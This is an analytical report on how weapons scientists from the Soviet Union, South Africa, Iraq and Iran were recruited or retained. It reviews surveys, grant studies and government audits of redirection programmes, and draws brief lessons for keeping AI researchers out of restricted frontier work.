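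Some suspicious contacts began with the Russian government's approval. In 1992 Russia and Syria agreed to set up a Syrian centre for environmental protection that would also study defence against chemical weapons. Three of the Russians who worked with the centre had reportedly worked in the Soviet programme that developed the novichok nerve agents. In 1995 Russia's security service charged Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former general in the country's chemical defence troops, with shipping 800 kilograms of chemical weapons ingredients to Syrian buyers. The authorities later dropped the charges, so no court tested the evidence.

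Governments find it harder to object to teaching. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, report that in July 1998 Russia closed a training programme for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg on national security grounds. They saw such training as a growing part of the problem. There is no public evidence of what these students did afterwards.

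More is known about some other Iranians who studied in Russia. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* profiles senior scientists whom Israel killed in June 2025. At least three of the eleven on Israel's list had Russian doctorates. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi finished his doctorate in Moscow in 1997, and within a few years he was in charge of diagnostics for Iran's bomb programme. His degree was in theoretical physics, which universities everywhere teach to foreigners.

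### The 300 emigrants

Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, gave the only overall estimate of how many bioweapons scientists emigrated. He said in the late 1990s that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian arm of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, had employed about 9,000 scientists and engineers, so roughly 3 percent had left.

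Nobody knew how many of the 300 had gone to countries that might want biological weapons. Ten biologists in a weapons laboratory might be a more serious concern than 300 in American and European universities. The estimate also omits what the scientists had worked on, and it excludes the military and agricultural institutes, which had employed about 25,000 people. Even the total is uncertain. Shalkovskyi attributes a figure of 3,000 to the same official, so one of the two numbers is probably a copying error. If 3,000 were right, a third of Biopreparat's scientists would have left.

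### South Africa and Libya

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, which President de Klerk disclosed in 1993. The staff lost their jobs as the work ended. A group of them threatened to reveal secrets of the programme unless they were paid, reportedly about $1 million. There is no public evidence that they carried out the threat. But a government that has just given up its weapons is vulnerable to such threats, because the names of its foreign suppliers could embarrass it for years.

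South Africa's known leak came through a contractor. In 2004 South African police found parts of a uranium enrichment plant meant for Libya, packed in shipping containers at an engineering firm near Johannesburg. Gerhard Wisser, whose own company had supplied equipment for South Africa's enrichment programme, later pleaded guilty for his part in the deal. He had never been a weapons scientist, so grants for dismissed bomb designers would not have reached him.

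Wouter Basson, a cardiologist, ran South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast. After the military retired him in 1993, he made several trips to Libya, which wanted such weapons. He said the trips were for ordinary business, but what he did there remains disputed. The trips worried the American and British governments, which complained first to President F. W. de Klerk and then to his successor, Nelson Mandela. In 1995 Mandela's government rehired Basson as a military doctor, a post in which it could monitor him.

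This was denial, much as the Americans had practised it in Germany, except that his own government hired him. It was also quick and cheap, since it concerned only one man. But it gave a state job to someone whom prosecutors later charged with murder, drug trafficking and other crimes, though a court acquitted him in 2002. Rewarding the people a government fears most may also teach others that they can get a job by travelling to a country like Libya.

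Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003. It had bought most of its nuclear equipment abroad and had few people who could make it work, so there was much less expertise to redirect than in Russia. The United States and Britain paid for some civilian projects in fields such as nuclear medicine and desalination. The Libyan state collapsed in 2011, and little is publicly known about where its specialists went.

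### A. Q. Khan

Libya's supplier was a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who directed Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory. Khan had learned about enrichment while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s, and he took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. There he became a national hero with a large budget, a good income and a laboratory named after him, so he had none of the problems that the science centres tried to solve. From the late 1980s, his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

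The network also offered bomb designs, and had approached Iraq in 1990 without being asked. The IAEA's experts examined a set of designs in Libya in January 2004. Investigators later found copies, some of them more recent, on computers belonging to network members in different places. The agency reported in 2015 that it had found no activities in Iran directly traceable to the network's design information, so having the documents may have mattered less there than inspectors first feared.

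Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him. The government said he had acted without its authority. He later withdrew the confession and suggested he had taken the blame for others. How much the army knew is still unclear, but he probably could not have shipped so much equipment for so long without some official help or serious neglect.

Khan's case shows that a good job can give a scientist far more to sell. He had a working laboratory, trusted suppliers and the freedom to deal with foreigners, while an unemployed designer has only their own knowledge. Supervision would probably have done more than pay to stop him. Poverty could still make other scientists easier to recruit.

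### Iraq after 2003

The invasion of March 2003 put Iraq's former weapons scientists out of work almost at once. The occupation authorities dissolved the army and barred senior members of the ruling Ba'ath Party from public jobs, and many leading scientists had belonged to the party. That December, the US State Department announced a redirection programme with an initial $2 million, less than a tenth of what the United States had first given to the ISTC. Worsening security also made it dangerous for a scientist to be seen taking American money.

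Insurgents were looking for chemists by then. American inspectors found that one group had recruited a Baghdad chemist to make nerve agent and mustard gas. He had no experience with weapons and failed to make either.

Islamic State, which captured Mosul in 2014, was more successful and later used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria. One of its chemical weapons specialists, known as Abu Malik, had worked at Saddam Hussein's main chemical weapons plant. According to the US military, he joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005 and died in an American air strike in January 2015. American forces captured another specialist, Sulayman Dawud al-Afari, in 2016. Officials said he too had worked for Saddam's weapons industry. He later told The Washington Post that he had been a government geologist in Mosul and had agreed to help because Islamic State had become the government and he wanted to keep his salary.

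The recruitment is proven in these two cases, but it is less clear that a better redirection programme would have prevented it. Abu Malik joined the insurgents early and may have believed in their cause. Al-Afari already had a civilian job, but that did not prevent his recruitment when the employer changed.

### How Iran kept its team, and what happened to it

Iran shut down its organised bomb programme, known as Amad, in late 2003, but tried hard to keep the staff. According to the IAEA, they stayed on to document what they had achieved. The archive Israel seized includes a memorandum on the explosives team, with the instruction that the personnel "should be used and their scattering prevented". In planning meetings in August and September 2003, the programme's leaders divided the work into overt activities, which they could explain as something else, and covert ones. Tehranchi assured his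 colleagues that the number of staff would not fall. Some of the work moved to universities, where the scientists could also train their successors.

This is an unusually clear record of a state preserving its ability to build weapons by keeping the people who knew how. No one had to emigrate or break a contract, and many of them held ordinary academic posts. Inspectors looking for a secret workshop could easily have overlooked a physics department. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement could likewise miss a restricted team that a company or government had moved into permitted research and kept together.

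Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists before 2025 and many more in the war of June that year. Its armed forces named eleven of those killed in the war. The Institute for Science and International Security counted 19, including the wife of one of the eleven and an AI expert who may not have been a target. *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (Swan and Nuki, 2025) puts the number above 30. The eleven named by Israel averaged 60 years old, and nine of them had worked on Amad.

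Iran moved the survivors to secure locations, while Israel reportedly kept a list of about 100 of them and warned that it would kill those who worked on nuclear weapons. The scientists also had reason to fear their own government. Ynetnews' *Dead men walking* reports that in August 2025 Iran hanged a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, whom it accused of giving Israel information that helped kill his colleagues. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, the first strikes killed the head of SPND, the organisation that had inherited Amad's staff. A later strike killed its research chief, Ali Fouladvand, according to KQ2.

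How much this set Iran back is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that knowledge can be "forgotten, lost, or suppressed", and that only a few people may have understood how the parts of a secret programme fitted together. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) argues that Iran will still have the expertise to build a bomb after the war. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, similarly argues that nobody can dismantle knowledge the way they can dismantle a centrifuge. An expert quoted in PBS's *Strike on Iran* thought Israel had chosen the older scientists because they were the foundation of the programme, but added that Iran had been training others for at least a decade.

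Iranian officials insist that the attacks failed. One claimed in 2025 that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, and PressTV's *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026) reports the same message from the country's atomic energy organisation. Officials would say this whether or not it was true. The president of the university that lost five professors more candidly said that filling the gap would take time. He is probably right, since the dead included people who had developed and tested the components.

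### What moved people, and who helped them

Money played some part in most of these cases, but fewer involved poverty. A Russian defence expert said at the time that low wages drove the Miass engineers. Danilenko's company was struggling, but Khan and Basson were not poor. Lost status may explain some of what pay does not, since Domaradskij had directed an institute and Basson had run a weapons programme. A research grant can restore some of a scientist's standing as well as income, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone used to running a large organisation.

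Contacts may matter more than desperation or skill. Domaradskij was desperate and highly qualified, but he got nowhere when he approached an embassy on his own. Rubtsov arranged the Miass engineers' jobs and travel, and Wisser already knew the people in Khan's network. Danilenko is the exception, because his letter happened to reach someone who understood what he could do. Most of the useful contacts looked like normal business or science, so a redirection programme that introduces scientists to foreign partners needs to know who those partners are.

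Physical coercion was rare in the former Soviet cases. It mattered most where armed groups or governments already controlled people's lives and no grant could have changed that, as in Mosul and in Iran after 2025.

Scientists' own governments were often involved in the sales too. Russia approved the centre in Syria and allowed the course in St Petersburg before later closing it. Yet when Russia decided to stop engineers from going to North Korea, it could arrest dozens of them and threaten to break diplomatic relations with that country. Programmes that pay individual scientists assume that their government wants them to stay out of foreign weapons work. If the government doesn't want this, or its officials disagree, the payments may achieve very little.

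### The transfers nobody found

The number of known cases is a poor guide to the total, because both sides of a successful transfer have every reason to keep it secret. Suppose five transfers have come to light. There were about ten in total if investigators discover half of all transfers, and about 100 if they discover one in twenty. We cannot tell from the five cases which estimate is closer, because nobody knows how many transfers investigators missed.

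The cases that surface are also unrepresentative. Police are more likely to notice 32 engineers at an airport than one who answers technical questions by e-mail. People who accept an offer are less likely to talk about it than people who refuse, because they may face prison. There are also errors that exaggerate the spread, because laboratories seeking aid, exile groups and intelligence services all had reasons to spread alarming stories.

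Cases can take many years to come to light. Danilenko signed his contract with Iran around the end of 1995, but the press did not name him until 2011. Khan first sold to Iran more than 15 years before he confessed publicly. Anyone still relying in 2005 on the absence of confirmed cases in 1994 would have missed Danilenko, who had already spent about six years in Iran and gone home.

The best check comes from programmes that outsiders have examined from within, because that evidence does not depend on catching anyone in transit. In Libya, inspectors found the work of Khan's network. In Iran, the seized archive and the IAEA's inquiries point to at least one former Soviet weapons specialist, though Israel has not made the whole archive public. No outsider has had comparable access to North Korea's missile programme, which is the subject of some of the most serious claims of former Soviet help.

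## Surveys and natural experiments: whether grants change what scientists do

The case histories cover people who went abroad, with little about the far larger number who stayed. Sociologists surveyed scientists still working in Russia to find out how many would have left and whether a grant would have changed their minds. An economist later used the eligibility rule of an emergency grant programme to measure the grants' effects.

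### What weapons specialists wanted in 1999

*Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) reported surveys of staff in five closed nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises, and no other survey came as close to the people foreign governments most wanted. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, commissioned the work from Valentin Tikhonov, a Russian sociologist of migration who had studied the closed cities several times in the 1990s. The nuclear cities included Sarov and Snezhinsk (formerly Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70), where the warhead designers worked. One of the missile enterprises was in Miass, where North Korea's recruiter had found his engineers in 1992.

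More than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned under $50 a month. This was partly because the collapse of the rouble in August 1998 cut the dollar value of every Russian salary, but most of the staff also felt poorer.

| Answer | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Had to take a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Reported that conditions had worsened since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
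| Would like to work or live abroad | 14% | 25% |

The group under more financial strain was less eager to leave, so hardship cannot be the whole explanation, even though 85 percent of those who wanted to work abroad gave economic reasons. The missile enterprises were in or near open cities, so their staff may have known more about foreign jobs. Second jobs may also have replaced emigration, since a physicist who earns extra money in the evenings can support a family without leaving Sarov.

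Among the missile specialists, 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex, the most worrying answer. In the nuclear cities, 6 percent were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent said that only the pay mattered: "after all, I will be working, not robbing or killing."

Most would-be emigrants had other places in mind. Nuclear specialists most often named Western Europe, then North America, and those who mentioned the Middle East mainly meant Israel. When asked which countries they would reject, 59 percent ruled out Iraq, 33 percent Libya, 24 percent Iran and 16 percent North Korea. Some may have listed only the countries that came to mind, and as many people ruled out Israel as North Korea, so these figures don't show that the other 84 percent would have gone to North Korea. Missile specialists ruled out fewer countries, and only 11 percent rejected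 Iran.

### How many of the willing left

Most weapons specialists who were interested in working abroad did not go. In mid-1992, 46 percent of the scientists, engineers and managers at nuclear weapons facilities were interested in a job outside Russia. Over the rest of the decade, an average of about 1 percent of specialists a year took one. Even if everyone who left between 1992 and 1999 had been among the 46 percent, only about one in six of those interested would have gone. Those who applied for permanent residence abroad mostly went to Israel, Germany or the United States.

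By 1999, interest in working abroad had fallen steeply. In one account of Tikhonov's results, 9 percent of nuclear specialists wanted to go. Carnegie's own summary gives 14 percent, perhaps because the two figures cover different groups of staff. Only a third of the 9 percent, or about 3 percent of the nuclear specialists surveyed, were looking for a foreign job. Among missile specialists, a quarter wanted to go and a fifth of those, or 5 percent overall, were looking.

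The Western programmes had been paying scientists for about five years by then, but the change since 1992 could have other causes. The people keenest to leave in 1992 may have gone abroad or into business by 1999, and those who remained had had seven years to learn what foreign employers wanted. The government also raised nuclear weapons scientists' pay sharply in 1999 and 2000. Separating the effect of the grants from these other factors required comparing scientists who received grants with scientists who did not.

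### Grant holders and everyone else

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) made that comparison. Deborah Yarsike Ball was a national security analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They had complained in a memo for PONARS Eurasia that they had seen no evidence the programmes worked. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been refused, and 38 percent had never applied.

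Ball presented the results in a lecture at the Kennan Institute in December 2004. Twenty-one percent of the scientists would consider moving to a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 percent among those with a Western grant and 25 percent among those without one. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

These three percentages are not quite consistent. If half the sample was at 12 percent and half at 25 percent, the overall figure should be 18.5 percent, and rounding cannot explain the reported 21. Grant holders would have to be about 31 percent of the sample to produce that total. The overall figure may be weighted to represent a wider population, or the two group figures may be statistical estimates that adjust for differences such as age. The discrepancy is too small to change the main finding, but it makes the exact size of the gap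 uncertain.

A gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the scientists were a simple random sample, the margin of error with two groups of about 300 would be roughly six points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because the scientists came from only twenty institutes and colleagues at the same institute tend to think alike.

The harder problem is that funders did not award the grants at random. Scientists who won them probably had better English, more foreign colleagues and better prospects, and might have avoided Iran anyway. Suppose that the grants changed nobody's mind and that there were two kinds of scientist, the well connected and the isolated. If 5.5 percent of the well connected and 31.5 percent of the isolated would consider working for a rogue state, and the well connected made up three quarters of the grant holders but only one quarter of the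 others, the survey would still show 12 percent among grant holders and 25 percent among the others. Both differences would have to be very large, so this kind of selection probably does not account for the whole gap, but it could easily account for half.

The refused applicants offer a better comparison than the scientists who never applied because, like the grant recipients, they had sought Western money. Ball reported the 25 percent for the two groups combined. If the refused applicants were as willing to go as those who never applied, initiative alone does not explain the gap. But there were only about 70 refused applicants, too few for a precise estimate, and being refused may have made some of them more willing to look elsewhere.

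Ball and Gerber also found that scientists with Western grants were less likely to consider working for a rogue state than those with only Russian grants. Both groups had won competitive grants, so the ability to win one does not fully explain the difference. Contact with Western colleagues may have given scientists something they did not want to lose, or the Western programmes may have attracted scientists who already preferred the West.

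Scientists also had reasons not to answer candidly. One who hoped to renew a Western grant would have been unwise to tell an interviewer that he might move to North Korea, while one with no grant had less to lose by admitting it. This would make grant recipients seem less willing to move than other scientists, even if the two groups were equally willing.

### Who took part, and who paid for the survey

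The Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so their survey included no warhead designers from Sarov or Snezhinsk. They instead surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. Some had done weapons-related research, and they were no more or less willing to go than their colleagues. That is some reason to think the results apply to weapons scientists generally, though a biologist who once had a defence contract lived very differently from a bomb designer in a closed city. Tikhonov had surveyed the designers but had not compared grant holders with others, so neither survey shows how a grant affected a designer's plans.

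The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey to find out whether its own grants were working. Ball's employer belonged to the Department of Energy, which ran two other redirection programmes. The figures may still be accurate, but both main findings suited the sponsors, since one showed that a threat remained and the other that grants reduced it. Ball ended the lecture by urging that the programmes keep adequate funding.

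Conditions had also improved before the interviews began. *From Crisis to Transition*, a 2001 paper from the Livermore laboratory, describes focus groups in which Russian nuclear physicists still complained about pay and status but could now earn a decent living from grants and contracts. A fifth of scientists were willing to consider working for a rogue state even when conditions were fairly tolerable. The share might have been higher in 1993, when the laboratories went unpaid, but there were few grants then, so a survey could hardly have compared scientists who had them with those who didn't.

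Older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing to go. The science centres' tendency to fund younger specialists may therefore have been less of a mistake than it seemed, at least if the young knew as much as their elders. The answers also suggest paying more attention to institutes in the provinces.

Most respondents felt morally responsible for how others used their research, and a majority approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Still, 21 percent of the sample would consider a job in one of the four countries. Many of them may have imagined ordinary research or teaching, since Ball described the question as being about work in their own field, which might involve weapons projects. The 21 percent therefore includes both people who would have built a weapon and people who would have refused.

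### What the gap could mean in departures

If the grants caused the whole 13-point gap, 13 fewer of every 100 funded scientists would be willing to consider working in a rogue state. The number of departures this prevents depends on what share of willing scientists actually leave, which nobody has measured. If one in a hundred did, a programme would have to fund about 770 scientists to prevent one departure, which would cost about $8.5 million at the ISTC's average of roughly $11,000 a person. If one in a thousand did, the cost would be about $85 million.

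Either sum might be a bargain if it kept an enrichment specialist out of a country that had everything else it needed, but a waste if it went to a junior chemist whom nobody was trying to recruit. These sums are averages, and a programme could lower the cost a great deal by finding the scientists whom recruiters wanted and could reach. But if selection explains half the gap, all of these costs double.

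### George Soros's cutoff

The best evidence that a grant changed behaviour comes from the International Science Foundation's $500 emergency grants, which the financier George Soros paid for and which reached over 28,000 scientists. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) studies the grant programme, and an earlier version (Ganguli, 2011) describes the programme's rules in detail.

Soros wanted the money to arrive fast, so the foundation had no time to judge each applicant's work. Its Russian and American board members decided instead to require at least three papers in listed Soviet or international journals since 1988. Applicants also had to certify that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992, had worked abroad for no more than three months that year, and meant to spend most of 1993 on their research. Every qualified applicant received $500, about a year's salary, and the first payments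 came within four months of the announcement.

This rule let Ganguli avoid the selection problem in Ball and Gerber's comparison. A scientist with three papers is probably much like a scientist with two, but only the first could get a grant. Nobody could qualify by quickly publishing another paper, because the foundation counted only papers that had appeared before it announced the programme. If the careers of the two groups diverged sharply afterward, the grant is the most likely reason.

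Economists call a comparison on either side of such a line a *regression discontinuity*. Because papers come in whole numbers, Ganguli could not find scientists with 2.99 and 3.01 of them, and someone with three had published half as much again as someone with two. A second method, *difference-in-differences*, allows for gaps that existed beforehand:

*effect of the grant = change among those who just qualified − change among those who just missed*

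Suppose, using invented numbers, that scientists who barely qualified for a grant fell from 0.8 papers a year to 0.6, while those who narrowly missed fell from 0.6 to 0.1. The first group fell by 0.2 and the second by 0.5, so the effect of the grant is 0.3 papers a year. Without it, the first group would have fallen to 0.3, half of what it published. The method assumes that both groups would have declined by the same amount without the money, which could be wrong if, for example, the slightly more productive scientists were also better at finding other support.

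Ganguli found that, among scientists near the eligibility cutoff, the grants more than doubled publications and made people more likely to remain in science, with effects that lasted for years. The effect on staying in science was strongest outside Moscow, where scientists were poorer and had fewer other sources of money. A single payment had these effects even though the foundation could hardly check how anyone spent it, and many grantees remembered using it for living expenses. A year's pay at the worst moment may have supported people until other grants became available, in which case paying quickly would be as valuable as paying generously.

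The result applies best to scientists near the cutoff. A famous physicist with forty papers had other ways to survive, so $500 might have had almost no effect.

### Who stayed in the country

The grant's likely effect on emigration was less obvious. A year's salary could support a family at home, but it could also pay for a plane ticket and the first weeks in a new country. In the 2011 version, Ganguli found that the individual grant appeared to reduce emigration only in Moscow. Leaving was easier from there, so there were more potential emigrants who might wait if they received the money. Elsewhere the grant kept people in science who might otherwise have gone into business, but had no detectable effect on emigration.

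Another programme seems to have made emigration easier instead. The foundation gave an extra $1,000 to the research teams of the scientists whose three best papers had appeared in the most influential journals. This raised the team leaders' output, which probably kept them attractive to foreign universities. A programme that helps scientists do good civilian work also improves their CVs, but the two grants went to different kinds of people, so the results don't show that paying teams always encourages departures.

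The usual destinations were the United States, Israel and Europe, so most of these departures probably posed little danger. Ball and Gerber's survey found that scientists around Moscow were the least willing to consider working in a rogue state, yet scientists there were more likely than others to move to the United States. A grant that reduces one kind of departure may therefore not reduce the other.

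Ganguli's method could not have detected a transfer of weapons skills, because it finds scientists through the addresses on their published papers. A scientist who joined a secret laboratory in Iran and stopped publishing would look the same as one who left science to open a shop in Omsk. A scientist who advised a foreign programme from home while still publishing would look like a success.

Soros's foundation also did not choose people for their knowledge of weapons. A warhead designer who had spent a career writing secret reports might not have had three papers in open journals. The study therefore provides strong evidence that modest grants kept impoverished scientists at work, but only indirect evidence about brain drain among weapons scientists. It makes part of the case for redirection more believable, because the science centres also paid small sums, and their longer projects may have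 affected each person more than a single payment did.

The size of the effect depended on how poor the scientists were. Studies of research grants in rich countries usually find small effects, because scientists who miss one grant can find another. Soviet scientists in 1993 had almost no other source of funding. AI researchers are much more like the scientists in rich countries, so an income grant would probably change their plans far less than it changed the plans of a chemist earning $7 a month.

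### What the emigrants brought with them

A scientist's departure matters only if people in the new country learn something from it. In *Immigration & Ideas*, Ganguli (2012) tested this for openly published science by following 809 Russian scientists who began publishing from American addresses between 1992 and 2002. American scientists had seen little of the Soviet literature, because few read Russian and most articles were untranslated. If the immigrants brought knowledge with them, American scientists should have cited their Soviet-era papers more after the move.

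To find out, Ganguli took papers published between 1980 and 1990, well before the authors moved, and matched each emigrant's papers with similar ones by scientists who stayed in Russia. The matched papers had followed similar citation trends up to the move. Ganguli excluded citations by the emigrants themselves and by anyone writing with a Russian co-author. After the move, American citations to the emigrants' papers rose relative to those of the matched papers. The increase was small and lasted only a few years, but it was statistically significant.

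These papers were already in print, so in principle any American could have found them without hiring the author. Yet they spread better once the author was nearby, which fits the argument that documents alone convey knowledge poorly. Unwritten skills should depend on people even more. But a citation may reflect politeness to a new colleague as much as an idea that changed someone's research, and an academic who gives talks at American universities reaches many more people than a recruit locked inside a weapons programme.

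The effect was larger in the life sciences and chemistry than in physics and mathematics. One possible reason is that laboratory work depends more on know-how, which would agree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of bioweapons. But Soviet physics and mathematics may instead have been better known abroad, so the immigrants had less to add.

Other researchers have measured how the arrival or loss of scientists affects the people around them, with mixed results. Ganguli cites a study by Moser and colleagues (2011), which found that American chemists patented more in the fields that German-Jewish refugees had joined. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians became less productive when Soviet mathematicians in the same subfields arrived after 1991. One plausible reading is that newcomers help most when they know something the locals do not, and compete with them when they know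 the same things. On that reading, a country without an enrichment programme would benefit from foreign enrichment specialists, as the American chemists did from the refugees.

The emigrants were also unusually able. Compared with those who stayed, they were younger, had published more and were more likely to have worked with a foreign co-author. Among nuclear weapons specialists in 1992, though, the best and most experienced showed no interest in working abroad. Some of the most capable people in the missile industry did want to go.

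### What AI researchers have said they would do

Surveys of AI researchers have asked related questions, but under very different conditions. In 2019, Zwetsloot and colleagues asked 524 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences where they might move and why (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain and Canada. Respondents most often named professional opportunities as a reason for choosing a country, ahead of lifestyle, politics and personal ties.

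The 2019 answers are now mainly of historical interest because they came before chatbots had made the field rich, and from conference authors, who include many students and professors who have never worked on a frontier model. Respondents also answered for a world in which research was legal everywhere. If an agreement restricted frontier work in the United States and Britain, the most attractive destinations would lose much of their appeal. It would then matter most how many people would follow the work to a country outside the agreement, and the survey gives no figure for that. If professional opportunities still mattered most to researchers, interesting permitted research might do more than money to keep them from leaving.

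*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang and colleagues, reports that the same survey also found overwhelming opposition to AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less to other military uses such as logistics. So researchers do object to some work on moral grounds, but they may not object to restricted research, which many of them have regarded as useful throughout their careers. Ball and Gerber's results are another reason not to rely on such attitudes.

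The gap between how many Russian weapons scientists wanted to emigrate and how many did is probably a poor guide to what AI researchers would do. Many people in the closed cities had no foreign contacts and no idea how to find a job abroad. AI researchers publish in English, have former colleagues all over the world, and many have already emigrated once, so more of those who wanted to leave could do so. But they are also far better off, so fewer would need to leave for the money.

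If governments ever pay AI researchers to stay out of restricted work, they could choose recipients by a fixed rule, as Soros's foundation did. The rule might be a minimum number of months spent on frontier training, and evaluators could then compare people just above and just below the cutoff. If a panel picked the most deserving applicants instead, evaluators would face the same difficulty as Ball and Gerber. They would also need a better measure than publications, since companies already keep much of their research unpublished and a researcher who joined a secret project would have reason to stop publishing. Evaluators could use tax or employment records to see who had left a known employer, but not whether they had joined a secret one.

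## Audits: what reviewers found in the redirection programmes

In surveys, scientists were asked what they might do if a foreign government offered them work. Auditors of the redirection programmes asked the simpler questions of who got the money and what they did for it.

The National Research Council assessed the ISTC in 1996, after its first two years. Its committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 of the roughly 12,500 grant recipients. It concluded that the centre had met its main objective of giving weapons scientists civilian work, and that the research was good. At Arzamas-16, about 50 projects paid 1,200 scientists for roughly half their time. At some institutes, the grants made up 10 to 50 percent of the budget. One scientist told the committee that the ISTC, unlike many Russian institutions, was not corrupt.

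The committee also found, however, that the centre had done little to help Russia move to a market economy and had reached too few biologists and chemists. Many Western collaborators visited perhaps once a year, although the committee thought regular contact with the West was one of the best safeguards against offers from hostile governments.

These findings are good evidence that the centre provided real work, but weaker evidence that it kept anyone from selling weapons knowledge. The scientists the committee met had a strong incentive to praise the grants, and the committee did not compare them with scientists who received no grants. The committee believed that the participants at Arzamas-16 came from weapons work but admitted that this was hard to verify. At the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, which had lost half its staff since 1990, researchers did not know or would not say where their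 best colleagues had gone.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already pointed out in 1995 that a scientist with a part-time grant might spend the rest of the week on weapons. ISTC officials replied that the centre had never aimed to stop all weapons research in Russia. The committee accepted this and found no sign that ISTC money had paid for military work.

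### Money that stayed in America

The US Department of Energy ran two programmes of its own. IPP, which began in 1994, tried to turn weapons scientists' research into commercial products. Staff at the department's national laboratories, including the weapons laboratories, proposed and supervised the projects. Later projects needed an American company to match the department's contribution. NCI followed in 1998, when the United States and Russia agreed to create civilian jobs in the closed nuclear cities and help Russia shrink its weapons complex. It started in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk.

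The first audit of IPP covered 79 projects and 15 institutes, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The programme had spent $63.5 million by June 1998, and 63 percent of that money had stayed in the United States, mostly at the national laboratories. The auditors could not tell how much of the rest reached scientists, because the institutes first deducted overhead, taxes and other fees. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) credits IPP with employing weapons scientists on research, but not with creating the long-term commercial jobs it was supposed to produce.

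The auditors found that some of the people the programme paid were still working on Russian weapons. Senator Jesse Helms called this "absolutely unacceptable", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Report Criticises Programme to Help Russian Scientists* (1999). The auditors also warned that some projects could produce knowledge useful to the Russian military, but they found no evidence that any had.

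NCI did no better at getting money to Russia. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) reviewed all 26 NCI projects and found that 70 percent of the $15.9 million spent by December 2000 had stayed in the United States. The projects employed about 370 people, mostly part-time, so the programme had spent about $43,000 per person employed. Energy Department officials said these were start-up costs that would fall once companies began to invest. That was a reasonable defence of a two-year-old programme, but IPP had kept nearly as large a share in the United States over more than four years.

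About half of NCI's projects were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. They included school exchanges, medical equipment and small-business loans that went mostly to shops. The department argued that improving the towns would attract investors, but none of the industry officials the auditors interviewed said such improvements would influence them. Of eight projects meant to become lasting businesses, one had created jobs, at a company that six former weapons employees had started in Snezhinsk to sell and service bar-code equipment. Another project, to produce canola oil near Zheleznogorsk, failed partly because the mayor preferred barley, which could also be used to make beer and vodka.

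Russia wanted 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs in its nuclear cities. The most successful commercial employer the auditors saw there was an American computer company that had hired about 100 scientists in Sarov over seven years, without government help.

### The rest of the working year

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) examined 35 science-centre projects at nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine and found that the centres were following their monitoring procedures. Most problems the monitoring had uncovered were small. One Ukrainian scientist, for example, had charged a project for time he spent in hospital, and he paid the money back. In a more serious case, scientists on two projects at a Russian institute could not show that they had done all the work they had charged for, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute resolved the problem.

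The centres could not see what scientists did outside their funded projects. In 2000, three quarters of the senior weapons scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or less, out of the 220 that the centres counted as a full year. The contracts did not stop a Russian scientist from spending the remaining days on nuclear weapons for his own institute. The State Department replied that tracking people outside their projects would be impractical, though it did keep in touch with some of them.

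Even a part-time grant could change a scientist's finances. The centres paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4. A hundred days on a project paid about $2,100, roughly twice what an average worker would earn in 250 days. This income may have reduced the temptation to sell knowledge even on days the grants did not cover.

The auditors also found gaps in whom the centres reached. The State Department relied on each scientist's government to certify that he had worked on weapons. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence had never submitted a proposal, so the programme could not reach their staff.

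### Whom IPP paid

After the 1999 audit, Congress limited the national laboratories to 35 percent of IPP's money. It also barred IPP from paying anyone who was still working on chemical or biological weapons, or who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), which Congress released in January 2008, reviewed the programme after these changes. By then IPP had spent about $309 million and reported supporting over 16,770 people.

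The auditors selected 207 of the programme's 929 projects and found usable payment records for 97 of them, covering 6,453 people. Of these people, 54 percent claimed no weapons experience, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. About 15 percent were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union broke up and had probably never worked on its weapons. The department's guidance required at least 60 percent of a project's staff to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects did not meet this requirement.

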